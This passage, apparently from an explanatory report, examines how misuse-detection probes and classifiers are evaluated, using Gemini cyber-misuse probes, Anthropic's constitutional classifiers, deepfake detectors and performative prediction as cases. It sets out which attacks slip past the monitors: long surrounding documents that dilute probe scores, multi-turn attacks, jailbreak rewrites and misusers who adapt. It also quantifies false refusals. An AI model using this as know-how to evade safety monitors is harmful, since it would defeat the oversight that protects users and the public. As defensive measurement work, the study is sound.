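These results concern training data, but they also suggest where a synthetic test is most likely to mislead. A probe that is trained on one kind of conversation and fails on the other kinds in a generated set will probably also fail on a kind that nobody thought to generate. A company can check this before deployment, without real traffic. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the probes transferred better between generated kinds than between real ones.

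Most of the experiments also assumed that the company could describe its traffic in advance, because the more detailed prompts listed the kinds of conversation in the evaluation datasets. With a general prompt, which only defined the task and gave one example, the instruction-following probes reached an average AUC of just 0.71 after 590 examples.

### Cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to find in public data than high-stakes conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise these requests from the activations of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in user-facing versions of Gemini.

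The negatives included hard ones, because defensive security work often looks like an attack. For example, someone may ask how a well-known breach happened or ask for a program to be checked for weaknesses. The researchers kept hard negatives separate from ordinary requests and reported the error rate for each test set. Their main results are error rates at a single threshold, not AUCs.

They chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The error rate below is the share of negatives flagged or the share of attacks missed:

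| Test set | Where it came from | Averaging linear probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negatives flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | Real traffic and other datasets | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | Security experts | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Long security conversations | Synthetic | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Ordinary requests with long documents | Real requests with public code added | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
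| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Security experts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks with long documents | Short attacks with code added | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Synthetic | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by known methods | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Automated red-teaming | Short attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The linear probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks that came with long documents. An evaluator who tested it only on short prompts would have expected it to catch 86 per cent of attacks.

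### Why long documents defeated the linear probe

The linear probe gives every token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) × Σ wᵀxⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the model's activations at token j, and w is the list of weights the probe has learned. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. The attack alone scores 5. In a document of 900,000 tokens, about the average length of the ordinary long requests, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

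An attention probe, which gives more weight to the tokens it scores as relevant, still missed 88 per cent of these attacks. The new probe instead calculates a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so a short attack can produce a high score no matter how much code surrounds it.

The disadvantage of keeping the highest result is that a long document gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each window of harmless text has a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A request of 1,000 tokens then has about a 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm, while a document of 900,000 tokens has about a 9 per cent chance. Several of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tried had this problem:

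| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged | Ordinary short requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (linear) | 99% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Highest running average (linear) | 2% | 14% | 1.0% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 0% | 82% | 1.1% |
| Highest ten-token window (the new probe) | 3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attention, with long documents in training | 1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

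The probe that used the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long requests. On ordinary short requests, it looked about as good as the linear probe. Without AUCs for the long documents, it isn't clear how much of this failure a different threshold would fix.

Training on long documents worked about as well as the new probe design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the new design after seeing the test results, so its figures may be slightly too good, but this is very unlikely to explain a drop in missed long attacks from 88 to 3 per cent.

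A comparison on ordinary benchmarks would have favoured the wrong design. Kramár and colleagues also tested the probes on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution. The attention probe had the higher median AUC on these datasets, at 0.983 compared with 0.979 for the new design, but it missed nearly nine in ten attacks when documents were long.

### What the new probes did not fix

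The new probe still missed 26 per cent of multi-turn attacks and 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. The training data contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones, which may partly explain the multi-turn miss rate. Kramár and colleagues say their work does not fully address multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both of those test sets but worse on most of the security questions. When the researchers used the probe for clear cases and sent the other 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

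The attack figures also depend on fairly few original requests. Experts assembled the short attacks, and the researchers made the jailbreak set by applying a list of alterations to fewer than a thousand of them. The resulting test prompts, about 17,000 in total, contain much less information than 17,000 unrelated attacks would. The set of long security conversations was smaller still. Its published error rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that it contained 61 conversations. If so, the new probe's FPR of 11 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 22 per cent.

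Kramár and colleagues made sure that every test set differed from the training and validation data, which is a harder test than a random split. But researchers can only build in differences they can anticipate and simulate, such as long documents. Real misusers' requests may differ from the experts' requests in ways that none of the nine test sets covers.

### Anthropic's measurements on live traffic

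Anthropic trained classifiers, largely on synthetic conversations, to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms from a random sample of 5,000 real conversations with Anthropic's users. An early version of the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic measured missed attacks on 10,000 synthetic prompts.

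A sample of 5,000 is small for this purpose. Suppose the model refused 2 per cent of conversations without the classifiers. The difference between two independent samples of 5,000 would have a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, so an increase of 0.38 points would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from zero to about 0.9 points.

The later figure is a different measurement, taken in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real conversations without acting on the result. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

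Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is an uncertain increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the 0.05 is the total share of queries that the new system flagged. The figures also come from different models and different months.

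Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison by reporting a production refusal rate of 0.073 per cent for their own version of the earlier design. The new system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the new system, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent, so its main advantages over them were its cost and its resistance to attack.

The same figures show how well a public dataset predicts false alarms in deployment. For two of the systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations:

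| System | Refusal rate on WildChat | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads requests and replies together | 0.1% | 0.038% |

WildChat overstated the refusal rate on live traffic in both cases, which is the safer direction for an error. Thresholds that gave the two systems the same refusal rate on WildChat also gave them rates on live traffic that differed by almost a factor of two. Even real conversations from another chatbot are therefore only a rough guide to the refusal rate in deployment.

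The 0.05 per cent figure may slightly overstate the FPR, because some of the flagged queries may have been real misuse. If 1 query in 10,000 were misuse and the system caught 90 per cent of it, the FPR would be 0.041 per cent and the precision would be 18 per cent. If there were no misuse, the FPR would be 0.05 per cent and the precision would be zero.

Cunningham and colleagues used red-teamers to measure how well their classifiers resist attack. Red-teamers know they are taking part in a test and work on a fixed list of questions. The results are useful for comparing systems, but they don't show what share of real misuse the classifiers catch. Measuring that would require an audit of unflagged conversations.

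### Deepfakes in circulation

Deepfakes (images, audio or video generated or altered with AI) are an exception to the shortage of real positives because they often circulate in public, where evaluators can collect them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that were circulating in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of a deepfake detection platform, and it covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

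Researchers tested leading open-source deepfake detectors on new material. The detectors had done well on earlier academic datasets, but their AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. A fall of half would take an AUC of 0.95 to 0.48, about the same as guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

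This drop is much larger than the one the high-stakes probes had on their outside datasets. One likely reason is that deepfake tools had changed since researchers built the academic datasets, so the detectors relied on traces that newer tools no longer leave.

The test may also have been harder than ordinary use because of how the videos were collected. People usually submit a video to a detection service because they suspect it, so the genuine videos in the collection probably include many hard negatives. A social network that scanned every upload would have mostly easy negatives and might see a higher AUC. A journalist checking suspicious clips would face a mix closer to the study's.

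The benchmark also becomes less representative over time. It is a good sample of what people were sharing in 2024, but a detector that does well on it now may have learned to recognise that year's tools.

### When people respond to the classifier

In all these tests, the data stay the same whatever the classifier does. In deployment, some people change their behaviour when a system refuses a request or suspends an account, so the distribution of the data depends partly on the classifier.

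Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of this in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a classifier with settings θ. The classifier's real performance is its average loss on that distribution:

performative risk(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

An ordinary test uses data from a fixed distribution, usually collected before deployment. A classifier can minimise its loss on that data and still do badly on data that its own deployment has changed.

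One response is to retrain the classifier whenever the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable classifier if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to small changes in the classifier. A stable classifier is the best available for the data that result from its use, so retraining doesn't change it. A response that weak is plausible for loan applicants who gradually adjust their finances, but less so for determined misusers, who may switch to a different approach after a single refusal.

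Suppose a misuse classifier has an AUC of 0.92 before deployment. After deployment, 30 per cent of misusers change their requests so much that the classifier ranks those requests no better than chance. Its AUC in deployment falls to 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.79, but repeating the original test would still give 0.92.

Harmless users adapt too. Someone whose security question is refused may add their reason for asking, which changes the harmless messages the classifier has to judge. A shadow deployment cannot capture either kind of response, because users never see the classifier's decisions. Anthropic's 0.05 per cent is therefore an estimate of the false alarm rate before people react to that system.

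Adding difficult attacks to a test set is of limited help. Kramár and colleagues included automated red-teaming, but they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A true positive rate on a fixed set of attacks is best read as a measure of how well the classifier detected those attacks on the date of the test.

A company that watches only its own flags may not notice when its classifier starts missing more misuse. Suppose a million conversations a month contain 100 cases of misuse, and the classifier catches 90. A few months later, it catches only 55. Perhaps some misusers gave up, leaving 61 cases, of which the classifier misses six. Or perhaps half of the misusers changed their approach, and the classifier now misses 45 of 100 cases. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably find no misuse in either situation,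 so the company would need a much larger audit, or reports from outside, to tell them apart.
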